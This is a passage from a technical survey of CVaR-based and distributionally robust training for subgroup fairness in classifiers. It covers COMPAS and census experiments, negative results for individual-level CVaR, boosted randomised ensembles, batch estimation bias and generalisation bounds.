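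Of the three tests, the recidivism test bears most directly on group disparities. It used COMPAS data, which records whether people convicted of crimes reoffended. The researchers trained linear classifiers with α = 0.4 and split the test cases in seven ways by demographic features or type of offence. For each split, they took the higher of the two groups' error rates and averaged it over 100 random divisions of the data. The first column of numbers below gives that average in percent, and the others give changes in percentage points.

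| Split | Average-loss training | Individual-level CVaR | Covariate-level, constant 0.01 | Covariate-level, constant 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +5.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

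Individual-level CVaR increased the error on the worse-off group in every split. Covariate-level training reduced it in six of the seven splits, usually by one or two points. The exception was the young, who had the highest error to begin with. In the paper's text, the largest reduction is 3%, for young against old, but in its table the largest is 2.6 points, for "other race".

Protecting the tail probably did not cause these gains. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, also reports results for larger smoothness constants. At 50 and 100, the error was higher than under average-loss training on every split. At 10, it was about the same, except for the young, for whom it was 2.2 points lower. Most of the improvement came at 0.01 and 0.001, where the procedure should be almost the same as average-loss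 training. The improvement should shrink as the constant approaches zero, but in six of the seven splits it was slightly larger at 0.001 than at 0.01. Some other difference in how the researchers fitted the models may be responsible.

The classifiers also had the demographic labels among their features, so the training was not group-blind. Because the table reports only the worse side of each split, it cannot show whether the gap between the two sides narrowed.

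### CVaR over named groups

When group labels are available, a developer can avoid both the noise and the smoothness assumption by averaging losses within each group. Williamson and Menon arrive at group-level CVaR by first listing seven axioms that any reasonable summary of the group means should satisfy. Most of these axioms have a direct meaning for fairness.

Aversity requires the summary to be higher than the average group loss whenever the groups' losses differ, so that inequality counts against a classifier. Law invariance requires the summary to depend only on the losses and the groups' shares, not on which group has which loss. Convexity requires the summary of a weighted average of two sets of group losses to be no higher than the same weighted average of their summaries. Without convexity, Williamson and Menon argue, a developer could make a classifier look better by dividing people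 into finer groups. Two more axioms require that adding a constant to every group's loss adds that constant to the summary, and that multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the summary by that number. A technical condition rules out certain jumps in the summary.

Under the remaining axiom, monotonicity, lowering a group's loss can never increase the summary. Many natural measures of inequality violate it. Suppose a 10% minority and a 90% majority both have a mean loss of 0.30, and the summary is the mean plus one standard deviation. Lowering the minority's loss to 0.20 reduces the mean to 0.29 but raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.03, so the summary rises from 0.30 to 0.32. This summary is convex, and the axiom it violates is monotonicity, although Williamson and Menon exclude it for not being convex. CVaR satisfies all seven axioms, so a developer cannot improve it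 by making a better-off group worse off, which would be an easy way to shrink a simple gap between groups.

Their training objective applies the variational formula to group means. With L_G for the mean loss of a person's group, and α for the size of the tail, it is

minimise over the classifier and ρ: ρ + E[(L_G − ρ)+] / α.

Groups with a mean loss below ρ add nothing to the second term, so training concentrates on the groups that the classifier serves badly.

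The tail size, α, determines how much groups other than the worst-off one count towards the objective. In the ten-person example, any α up to 0.3 gives B's mean, 0.60, because B alone fills the tail. At α = 0.5 the tail also includes part of group A, and the value falls to 0.48. At α = 1 the value is 0.39, the mean over groups weighted by size, so minimising it is the same as average-loss training.

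Williamson and Menon's version for finite datasets weights all groups equally, whatever their size. With these weights, the example gives 0.45 at α = 1. Equal weights protect small groups better, but the ordering of the three levels no longer holds. At α = 0.8, group-level CVaR with equal weights is 0.488, higher than the individual-level value of 0.463.

One formula in the preprint by Williamson and Menon is inconsistent with their notation, in which α is the quantile where the tail begins. Under the formula, CVaR over n equally weighted groups is the average of the nα largest group losses, with nα rounded up. For ten groups at their level of α = 0.9, this would average the nine largest losses, but their definition gives only the largest. The formula is correct if α is instead the size of the tail.

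### Many classes and overlapping groups

A single mean loss per group hides differences in the kinds of mistakes a classifier makes, as with the lender whose classifier made 12 mistakes in each group. These differences can take more forms when there are more than two labels. To address this, *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) separates people by true label as well as by group.

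Their method summarises losses first across people who share both a true label and a group, then across the groups within each label, and finally across the labels. They prove that if the summary at every stage is convex, monotone and consistent under shifts and rescaling, the overall measure is too. Groups can be defined by combinations of attributes, such as sex and race, which guards against a classifier that looks fair on each attribute separately but treats some combination badly.

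CVaR can serve as the summary at any stage, and Dentcheva and Tian give a formula that mixes it with the mean. For combining groups and labels, however, they chose a different measure, the mean plus a penalty on losses above the mean. For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂ and risks r₁ and r₂, it is

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + κ p₁p₂ |r₁ − r₂|,

where κ is between 0 and 1. The penalty acts on the gap itself, yet limiting κ to 1 keeps the measure monotone.

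They tested the method on US census data, using 100 random samples for each comparison. They measured the ratio of the lowest group's true positive rate to the highest group's, which is 1 when the classifier recognises positive cases equally well in every group. For predicting high income, the method raised this ratio across racial groups from 0.74, for an ordinary linear classifier, to 0.88. The best competing fairness method reached about 0.86. Across the sexes, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.95, which was not significantly different from the best competing method's ratio. Randomly changing the group labels of 20% of the training cases hardly affected either result.

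A second test trained classifiers on Californian data to predict public health insurance coverage and applied them to eight states, including California. The ratio across five racial groups rose from 0.75 to 0.82 on average. The method's F1 score, a measure of predictive quality, was the best of those compared in five states but the worst in Texas, Florida and Georgia. These results support penalising differences between named groups during training, but they are not evidence for CVaR itself. The method also needs a group label, which can be imperfect, for everyone in the training data.

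## When minimising CVaR gives no better classifier

The most serious negative results concern individual-level CVaR, the version that needs no group labels. Depending on the loss, the model and the data, minimising it can produce the same classifier as minimising the average loss, or one whose predictions carry no information.

### Zero-one loss

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of e and always gives the same answer for the same case. Under zero-one loss,

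CVaR at level α = min(1, e/α).

This holds because the weighted mean loss is now the share of the total weight that falls on mistakes. That share is at most 1, and also at most e/α because no weight exceeds 1/α. Giving the mistakes as much weight as possible reaches the smaller of these two limits.

The classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest CVaR at every α. Among classifiers with error rates below α, the two measures give the same ranking. Classifiers with error rates above α all have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR can't be used to rank them.

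Classifiers X and Y, introduced at the start, have error rates of 20% and 38% on a minority that makes up 5% of the population, and 10.5% and 10.45% on the whole population. At α = 0.2, CVaR is 0.525 for X and 0.5225 for Y, so minimising it selects Y, as average-loss training does. At α = 0.05, the minority's true share, both have a CVaR of 1 because each errs on more than 5% of the population, so the worst 5% of losses are all errors.

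Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved the general result for DRO based on f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes chi-squared, in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Zhai and colleagues extended it to CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. Both results hold because zero-one loss divides cases only into right and wrong, so if any case can be reweighted freely, the worst reweighted loss depends only on how many are wrong. A developer who trains several classifiers and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case error rate is therefore choosing by ordinary error rate.

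According to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, CVaR also equals the mean loss divided by α for any non-negative loss that is exactly zero on at least a fraction 1 − α of cases.

### Surrogate losses

Developers train on surrogate losses such as cross-entropy rather than zero-one loss. Cross-entropy takes a continuous range of values, so minimising its CVaR can produce a different classifier from minimising its mean. The two classifiers may still predict the same labels.

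If the classifier can take any form, at least one classifier with the lowest CVaR predicts the likelier label for everyone. This is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate and is also the target of average-loss training. For example, suppose 70% of people with identical features have label 1. A classifier that leans towards label 0 gives 70% of them the higher loss and 30% the lower one. Swapping the two predicted probabilities reverses those shares, which cannot raise the mean loss or CVaR. Hu and colleagues proved this result for f-divergence DRO with a class of losses that includes cross-entropy. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (Gupta, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) extended it, for two labels, to a wider family of objectives that includes CVaR.

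In practice, models have a restricted form and data is limited. Hu and colleagues showed that, under these conditions, solutions of DRO training are also solutions of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly predicted cases. The same follows for CVaR from its variational formula. With η fixed, minimising CVaR means minimising the average of (ℓ − η)+, which ignores every loss below η. If the model is a straight line that cannot fit everyone, the steeper loss may move the line towards a minority, but it may also move it towards outliers.

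Hu and colleagues tested DRO with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using 50 random splits of each. DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than average-loss training on all eight. The increase ranged from 0.1 percentage points on US census data (15.3% to 15.4%) to 5.6 on satellite images (25.2% to 30.8%). Their theorem implies that DRO's worst-case error rate was no better either. DRO did have the lowest worst-case cross-entropy loss, so the training had worked, but the lower loss did not lead to fewer errors.

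### Restricting the subgroups

Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to reweight only whole categories of cases, which the developer specifies. With a chi-squared limit δ that is not too large, the worst-case error rate is then

e + √δ × (standard deviation of the categories' error rates).

If every case is its own category, the standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)), which again depends only on e. With larger categories, it also depends on how evenly the mistakes are spread among them.

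The remedy reduced this worst-case error in 11 of 12 comparisons with average-loss training, but sometimes raised ordinary error considerably. When the categories were the classes of the census data, worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. In a letter-recognition task with finer categories, worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, but ordinary error almost doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

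Specifying categories gives up the main advantage of individual-level CVaR. Covariate-level CVaR, a compromise, uses only recorded features but has a similar weakness. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, point out that reweighting groups defined by the features alone does not change the optimal classifier. If the classifier can take any form, the best prediction for a person depends only on the outcomes of people with the same features, however much weight they get. Covariate-level training can therefore improve on average-loss training only when the model is too simple, or the data too scarce, to fit everyone well.

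### Networks that fit every training case

Neural networks often have more parameters than there are training cases and can fit every label. The loss on each training case then approaches zero, and so do the mean loss, CVaR and every group's average loss on those cases.

Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, so the weights might still influence which one training finds. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with importance weighting, which multiplies each case's loss by a weight. The weights affected networks early in training, but their effect faded once a network could separate the training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. When a linear classifier is trained with logistic loss on separable data, gradient descent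 approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest cases, whatever the weights are. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that a weight of 3 is equivalent to including the case three times, and extra copies do not move that boundary.

Unlike importance weighting, CVaR training changes its weights as the losses change. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analysed changing weights too. Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than cases, and linearly independent feature vectors. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the cases' feature vectors to the parameters. Whatever the weights, the total change is a combination of those vectors, and only one combination fits every label.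 Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same model.

They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

They also proved that in very wide neural networks the outputs become almost identical to those of average-loss training. That theorem and their theorem for logistic loss both require every case's weight to settle at a positive value. CVaR gives zero weight to cases outside the tail, so neither theorem strictly applies to it. Their simplest theorem does apply, provided that training reaches zero loss. All three theorems are idealised, because they assume linear or extremely wide models and unlimited training time.

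Regularisation, which penalises large parameters or large changes to them, can stop a network from fitting the data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that this restored some of the weights' effect, but objected that nobody knows how much regularisation produces the intended weighting. The 2022 paper shows why a small amount is not enough. With squared loss and a very wide network, if the training loss ends below ε, the outputs differ from those of unregularised average-loss training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. This result does not require positive weights. In the digits example, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, their solutions differed, but their training losses no longer reached zero.

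Wang and colleagues propose changing the loss instead. When a case is on the correct side of the boundary by a large margin z, its cross-entropy is roughly e^(−z). Multiplying this by a weight w gives

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)),

which is the same as reducing the margin by ln w. That is a fixed amount, so it becomes negligible as training makes the margins larger. If the loss instead falls like 1/z, the weight rescales the margin, and its effect never fades.

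The effect is weaker than the weight itself, though. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that for a loss that falls like 1/z^m, a weight of Q on minority cases multiplies their fitted values by only Q^(1/(m+2)), which is the cube root of Q when m = 1. This is consistent with the theory of Wang and colleagues, who recommend a weight of about 1,000 (10³) when the majority is ten times as large as the minority.

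In experiments on an imbalanced set of cat and dog pictures and a small sample of celebrity photographs, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Reweighting can therefore work even in networks that fit every training case. But these weights came from known classes or groups, so the experiments do not show that weights based only on individual losses would help the right people.

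### Unpredictable outcomes and the uniform classifier

No classifier can fit every label when people with the same features have different outcomes. Martinez and colleagues show that individual-level CVaR then has a different problem. If the tail is smaller than a critical size, the optimal classifier gives every class the same probability for everyone. With two classes, the critical size is twice the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve.

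Suppose that the features determine the true label, but 10% of the recorded labels are wrong at random. The unavoidable error rate is 10%, so the critical size is 0.2. The table gives the CVaR of the cross-entropy for three classifiers, which assign different probabilities to the likelier label:

| Tail size α | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.75 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.30 |
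| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

At α = 1, the best of the three is the calibrated prediction of 0.9. At α = 0.2, mislabelled people again make up half the tail, so the features are no help in predicting the recorded label there, and the best prediction is 0.5.

The general proof applies the same idea to a group that contains, for each combination of features, equal numbers of people with each label, as many as the rarest label allows. This group is exactly the critical fraction of the population. Within it, features carry no information about labels, so every classifier has a mean cross-entropy of at least the logarithm of the number of classes. The uniform classifier has exactly that loss on every person in the population, so no classifier has a lower CVaR at that tail size or any smaller one.

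Martinez and colleagues put the critical size at about 0.3 for the census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. It is probably much higher for COMPAS, where the task is to predict reoffending. The best classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained on COMPAS had an average error rate of about 31%. If most of that error is unavoidable, the critical size is around 0.6. Duchi and colleagues used α = 0.4 on COMPAS, which is below that estimate and may help to explain why individual-level training raised the error in every split of their data.

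A uniform classifier also closes the gap between groups, because it performs equally badly on all of them. Martinez and colleagues compared accuracy across four ethnic groups in the census data under a DRO method that also targets the worst-off fraction. With a tail of 0.4, accuracy ranged from 79.1% to 88.0%. With a tail of 0.15, it ranged from 55.5% to 57.1%. The largest gap shrank from 8.9 points to 1.6, but every group lost more than 20 points. They measured accuracy using labels drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, and always choosing the more likely label might have given higher accuracy.

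In the same data, the worst-off 15% under their own method was 89% white and 6% Black, while the whole dataset was 86% white and 10% Black. About half of this tail had high incomes, compared with less than a quarter of the population. The tail was made up of people whose incomes were hard to predict.

Their method, Blind Pareto Fairness, also tries to avoid needless harm to people outside the tail. CVaR alone does not reward better predictions for someone whose loss is below the edge of the tail, even if that person's outcome is certain. The method therefore gives every case at least a small weight. With a tail of 0.15, its accuracy was 62% to 68% in the four groups, better than DRO but far below the results at 0.4.

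*Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar effect by minimising (1 − ε) × CVaR + ε × mean loss. In the example with 10% wrong labels and α = 0.2, this moves the best prediction from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4ε. Even a tiny ε makes the classifier favour the more likely label, but at ε = 0.1 it gives that label a probability of only 54%. A difference that small could easily disappear in a finite dataset.

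### Randomised classifiers

The zero-one identity assumes a deterministic classifier. Zhai and colleagues drop this assumption by training several models and picking one at random for each decision. A person's loss is then the probability of being misclassified, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose five models each have 90% accuracy, and no two misjudge the same person. Any single model has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1, because the people it misjudges make up the worst-off 10%. If we choose among the five at random, half the population has a 20% risk of error and the other half has none. The average error rate is still 10%, but CVaR falls to 0.2. More generally, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error rate.

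The random choice could greatly help a minority. If one model's mistakes all fell on a group that made up 10% of the population, it would cut that group's error rate from 100% to 20%. But another 40% of the population, whom this model always judged correctly, would then face a 20% risk of error.

In this example a majority vote would do even better, since at least four of the five models classify each person correctly. But if three of the five models misclassify someone, the vote is always wrong about that person, while a random choice is wrong 60% of the time. Gupta and colleagues show that with two labels the worst-case error of a vote is at most twice that of the random choice. A vote is also deterministic, so the zero-one identity applies to it again.

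Randomising a classifier's predictions does not solve the problem of unpredictable outcomes either. Zhai and colleagues assume that each set of features has only one true label. Without that assumption, the balanced population from the uniform-classifier proof still exists. When there are two possible labels, every classifier, randomised or not, errs on half of that population. For tails up to the critical size, CVaR therefore cannot fall below 0.5, which tossing a coin achieves.

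### Boosted CVaR Classification

To find a good set of models, Zhai and colleagues use boosting, which trains models one after another and gives more weight to cases that the earlier ones got wrong. Their basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a model on the weighted cases.
2. Find the permitted weights, none above 1/α times the average, that make the most accurate model so far do as badly as possible.
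3. Train another model with those weights, and repeat.
4. Choose the probability of using each model so that the CVaR of the mixture is as low as possible on validation data.

Steps 2 and 4 are linear programs, and they are duals of each other when they use the same data. The accuracy of the best existing model under the worst weights therefore equals 1 minus the lowest CVaR that any mixture of the existing models can achieve.

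If training can always produce a model with a weighted error of at most g, a slightly regularised version of the algorithm brings the mixture's CVaR on the training data to within δ of g. The number of models it needs grows in proportion to ln(1/α)/δ². This guarantee adds little when a network fits every training case, because that network alone already has a training CVaR of zero. Any benefit would have to appear on new cases, which the theorem does not cover.

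The basic algorithm needs a new set of models for each α. To avoid this in their experiments, Zhai and colleagues used a variant, α-AdaLPBoost, in which a case's weight grows exponentially with the number of earlier models that misclassified it. These weights do not depend on α, so the developer can train one set of models and repeat only the last step for each α.

They tested it on COMPAS, CelebA (celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 10 and 100 classes). They trained 50 or 100 models per dataset and ran each experiment five times. On all four datasets, the mixture's CVaR on test data for small α was much lower than that of a single network trained on average loss. For large α the two were nearly equal, because the last step gave almost all the probability to the first model, which was trained on average loss. With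 30 models, training took three to six times as long as average-loss training.

Some of this improvement comes from mixing models at all, because a single deterministic network has a CVaR of 1 at any α below its error rate, and almost any mixture of different models will have a lower one. A random choice among networks each trained on average loss would have been a more informative comparison, but Zhai and colleagues did not report one. They also did not measure error rates for named groups, and they note that the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group loss.

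Gupta and colleagues measured error on named groups in their follow-up, but used chi-squared DRO instead of CVaR. On COMPAS, with four groups defined by race and sex, their best group-blind ensemble of small models reduced the worst group's error from 34.6% to 32.5%. AdaBoost, a standard boosting method that does not target subgroups, reached 32.6%, and a larger single network trained on average loss reached 31.7%. Ensembles of larger models made more difference on CIFAR-100, where they reduced error on the worst class from 64.0% to 56.8% with almost no change in average error.

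In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, lowering the tail error reduced accuracy for the majority. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mixture's average error was mostly higher than the single network's but lower than that of an equal mixture of all the boosted models. Zhai and colleagues call this trade-off inevitable if average accuracy does not improve, and leave open how much of the majority's accuracy it is fair to sacrifice.

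Randomised decisions are also easy to exploit. Zhai and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps applying for a credit card until a randomly chosen model approves them. If one model in five would wrongly approve an applicant, the chance of approval is 20% on the first attempt but 89% within ten. A lender could prevent this by drawing one model for each applicant and using it for all their applications. A large group's error rate would still be close to its expected value, but an applicant whose model misjudged them would get the same wrong decision every time.

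## Training on the worst-off fraction and the data it needs

The results so far concern classifiers that minimise CVaR exactly. In practice, developers approach the minimum in small steps, using only a sample of the population. Finding the minimum and estimating CVaR from a sample both get harder as α shrinks.

### The training loop

Most classifiers learn from random batches of cases. For each batch, average-loss training computes the gradient, which gives the change in mean loss for a small change in each parameter, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. CVaR training does the same with the batch's CVaR:

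1. Draw a batch of n cases and compute their losses.
2. Find the threshold η that a fraction α of the losses exceed.
3. Average the gradients of the cases above η and ignore the others.
4. Move the parameters a small step against this average, then draw a new batch.

If the ten people in the earlier example form a batch and α is 0.3, the three with losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 each get a third of the weight, and the other seven don't affect the step.

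The threshold η changes with the parameters, but the gradient needs no term for this change. Since η minimises the variational formula, a tiny change in η makes almost no difference to the formula's value. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) derives the gradient this way.

Software usually finds the threshold by sorting the losses. Agrawal, Doko and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time*, avoid a full sort. They pick a loss at random, split the others into higher and lower ones, and repeat this on only the part that contains the threshold. This can be ten times faster on large datasets, but the sorting hardly matters for a batch of a few hundred cases.

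Developers can also treat η as one more parameter and adjust it by gradient steps. Each case with a loss above η then contributes its gradient multiplied by 1/α, and the rest contribute nothing. At α = 0.05, only about 5% of a batch contributes, with each gradient multiplied by 20, so the steps are very noisy. In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) attribute the method's failures on neural networks to this noise. They instead change which cases enter the batch. Sampling starts uniform, and whenever a sampled case has a high loss, its chance of selection rises, up to a cap of 1/α times the uniform chance. Training therefore begins close to average-loss training and gradually concentrates on the highest-loss cases.

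Concentrating sampling on the highest-loss cases too early is risky, because a case with no chance of selection cannot return to the tail when its loss rises. Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prevent this by keeping every case's selection probability above zero. They prove that their method converges when the loss is convex.

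### What neural networks lose

With a convex loss, gradient methods with suitable step sizes get as close as desired to the lowest possible CVaR. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Curi and colleagues' result for non-convex losses assumes that the developer can solve a weighted version of average-loss training almost exactly in every round, which is computationally intractable in general. They note that gradient descent still often finds good networks.

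A case's contribution to the CVaR gradient drops abruptly to zero when its loss falls below η, which is a further difficulty because many convergence proofs require gradients without such jumps. *Non-asymptotic analysis of SGLD with discontinuous stochastic gradients* (2026) reviews the alternatives for non-convex problems, some of which guarantee only an approximate stationary point. At a stationary point, small changes to the parameters no longer help, but a much better classifier may exist elsewhere.

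Any classifier's CVaR is still a ceiling on its subgroup loss, however the developer found the classifier. Without convexity, the developer cannot know how much lower the ceiling could have been.

### Why small batches underestimate CVaR

Suppose 10% of the population have a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0. At α = 0.1, the population's CVaR is 1. In a random batch of ten people, the worst-off 10% is one person, so the batch's CVaR is its highest loss. About 35% of batches contain nobody with a loss of 1 and have a CVaR of 0, while the rest have a CVaR of 1. No batch can exceed 1 to offset the zeros, so the average across batches is about 0.65, below the population's CVaR.

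| Batch size | Cases in the tail | Average batch CVaR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove that the CVaR of a batch is, on average, at most the population CVaR. If η were fixed at the population's best value, the variational formula applied to each batch would equal the population CVaR on average. But calculating a batch's CVaR means choosing the η that minimises the formula for that batch, which cannot raise the average.

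They also show that the shortfall is at most a constant times B/√(αn), where B is the highest possible loss and n is the batch size. In the table, αn rises tenfold with each row and the shortfall drops to roughly a third, in line with the bound. Populations with only two loss values, like this one, come within a constant factor of the bound, so no better general bound is possible. If the losses are spread out without large gaps, the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The variance of the gradient is at most proportional to 1/(αn). None of these results requires convexity.

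Underestimating CVaR can change which classifier training selects only if the size of the underestimate differs between classifiers. In experiments, Levy and colleagues found underestimates consistent with the theory, but the classifiers that minimised batch CVaR were closer to those that minimise the true CVaR than the team had expected.

Changing α can also have no effect when batches are very small. If a batch has fewer than 1/α cases, its tail is smaller than one case and its CVaR is its highest loss. With batches of 50, training at α = 0.01 is therefore the same as training at α = 0.02.

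### The cost of large-scale training

Levy and colleagues measure cost by the number of individual gradients needed to get within ε of the lowest CVaR, for convex losses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the costs are:

| Method | Gradients needed | Relative to average-loss training at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 1/ε² | 1 |
| CVaR, best method | 1/(αε²) | 20 |
| CVaR, η as an extra parameter | 1/(α²ε²) | 400 |
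| CVaR, all N training cases at every step | N/ε² | N |

They prove that no method that only samples cases can beat the second row in the worst case. Ordinary batches match that row only under extra conditions, such as a smooth loss. Without such conditions, keeping the shortfall below ε may take about 1/ε² steps with about 1/(αε²) cases per batch, or about 1/(αε⁴) gradients in total.

Levy and colleagues vary the batch size at random to reach the optimal amount of computation without those conditions. Most steps use a small batch, but occasionally a step uses a much larger one and compares the gradient on the full batch with the average of the gradients on its two halves. The difference measures how much the smaller size distorts the result, and the step adds it as a correction, scaled up because such steps are rare.

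The simple method worked better in experiments. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using two datasets: 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For CVaR, almost any batch of more than ten cases gave a small enough shortfall, while the random batch sizes made the gradients noisier and training slower. Using all the data at every step took 9 to 16 times as much computation as batches of 50 to 5,000 on the digits, and 27 to 36 times as much on ImageNet.

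The digit classifiers trained with CVaR or chi-squared DRO had 17.5% to 27% lower loss on the worst subgroup than those trained to minimise average loss, but their worst-group accuracy was only slightly better. The computation required is thus manageable, at least for models of this kind, but a shortage of data is harder to overcome.

### How many cases carry the signal

A training set of 10,000 cases has only 100 in the tail at α = 0.01, and 50 at α = 0.005. Even if the developer uses all the data at every step, only the cases in the tail determine the update. The tail changes during training, so more cases will have some influence overall, but at α = 0.01 the final classifier's CVaR is calculated from only 100.

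If s is the standard deviation of the losses in the tail, and m is the average amount by which they exceed η, the variance of the estimated CVaR in a large sample is approximately

(s² + (1 − α)m²) / (αn).

The sample size n appears only in the product αn, so halving α has about the same effect as discarding half the data, provided the spread within the tail stays the same. For example, if losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and n is 10,000, the standard error is 0.01 for the mean loss, 0.10 for CVaR at α = 0.02, and 0.14 for CVaR at α = 0.01.

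The training set is also a batch from the population, so its CVaR is on average lower than the population's, even for a classifier that was not trained on it. In the example with two loss values, if the share of high losses is lowered to match α = 0.01, the CVaR of 10,000 cases is on average 4% too low. Fitting the classifier to the same data widens the gap.

The price is higher when a narrower tail also contains more extreme losses. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* covers losses that may have infinite variance, assuming only that the average of ℓ^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is then proportional, up to logarithms, to

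(1/α) × n^(−λ/(1+λ)).

Halving α requires four times as much data for the same guarantee when λ is close to 1, and eight times as much when λ = 0.5. The paper also constructs a case in which one classifier has a strictly lower population CVaR than another, yet changing a single training example can reverse the choice between them. The probability of such a reversal falls only slowly as the dataset grows.

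### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how far a classifier's performance on the training data can be from its performance on the population. Curi and colleagues give a simple one for CVaR. It assumes that the n training cases are independent draws from the population, that every loss is between 0 and 1, and that the developer chooses from a finite set of H classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training CVaR of every classifier in the set is then within

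(1/α) × √(ln(2H/δ) / n)

of its population CVaR. For 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.03 at α = 1 and 0.33 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01 it is 3.3, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1.

The bound is also useless for a typical neural network, because ln H is about 22 million for a network with a million 32-bit parameters. *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (Lee, Park and Shin, 2020) replaces the number of possible classifiers, H, with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available classifiers can fit random noise.

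PAC-Bayesian bounds avoid counting classifiers too. The developer specifies a probability distribution over classifiers before seeing the training data, and training produces a new distribution. The more the second differs from the first, the weaker the guarantee. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, proved such a bound for losses between 0 and 1, with a main error term proportional to

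√(training CVaR × K / (αn)),

where K measures the difference between the two distributions, plus a logarithmic term. Here αn takes the place of the sample size, whereas Curi and colleagues' bound depends on α²n. The error also shrinks when training has made CVaR small. Even so, 100 tail cases are not enough. If the training CVaR is 0.3, n is 10,000 and the two distributions are identical, the full bound at 90% confidence is 0.46 for α = 0.1 but 1.05 for α = 0.01.

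Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, extended this approach to group-level CVaR. Their bounds apply to a single classifier drawn after training, while the earlier one concerns an average over many. If each of k groups counts in proportion to its size, the margin is

√(k × C / (2αn)),

where C combines the change in distribution with a logarithmic term. If the groups count equally, the smallest one dominates. With groups of 9,900 and 100, equal weights make the margin about five times as large at the same α. But proportional weights require α = 0.01 before the smaller group can fill the tail, while equal weights require only α = 0.5. Whichever weights the developer chooses, the guarantee for the smaller group depends mainly on its 100 members.

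Their bound for individual-level CVaR again has 1/α outside the square root. It compares the training CVaR with the average CVaR of fresh samples of the same size. This average is somewhat below the population CVaR, because samples underestimate CVaR, and the bound does not account for the difference.

### Choosing α without knowing the groups

The ceiling applies in full to a group only if α is no larger than the group's share of the population. A larger α loosens the ceiling and brings the method closer to average-loss training. If α is smaller than necessary, training relies on fewer cases and needs more computation, and unpredictable outcomes make up more of the tail.

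Sometimes no value of α avoids both problems. In the census income data, Black people make up about 10% of cases, so fully protecting this group requires an α of 0.1 or less. Martinez and colleagues estimated a critical tail size of about 0.3 for the same data. With α so far below that, the classifier that minimises CVaR would be uninformative if the model were flexible enough. At α = 0.3 the classifier can be informative, but the group's mean loss is only guaranteed to be at most three times the CVaR.

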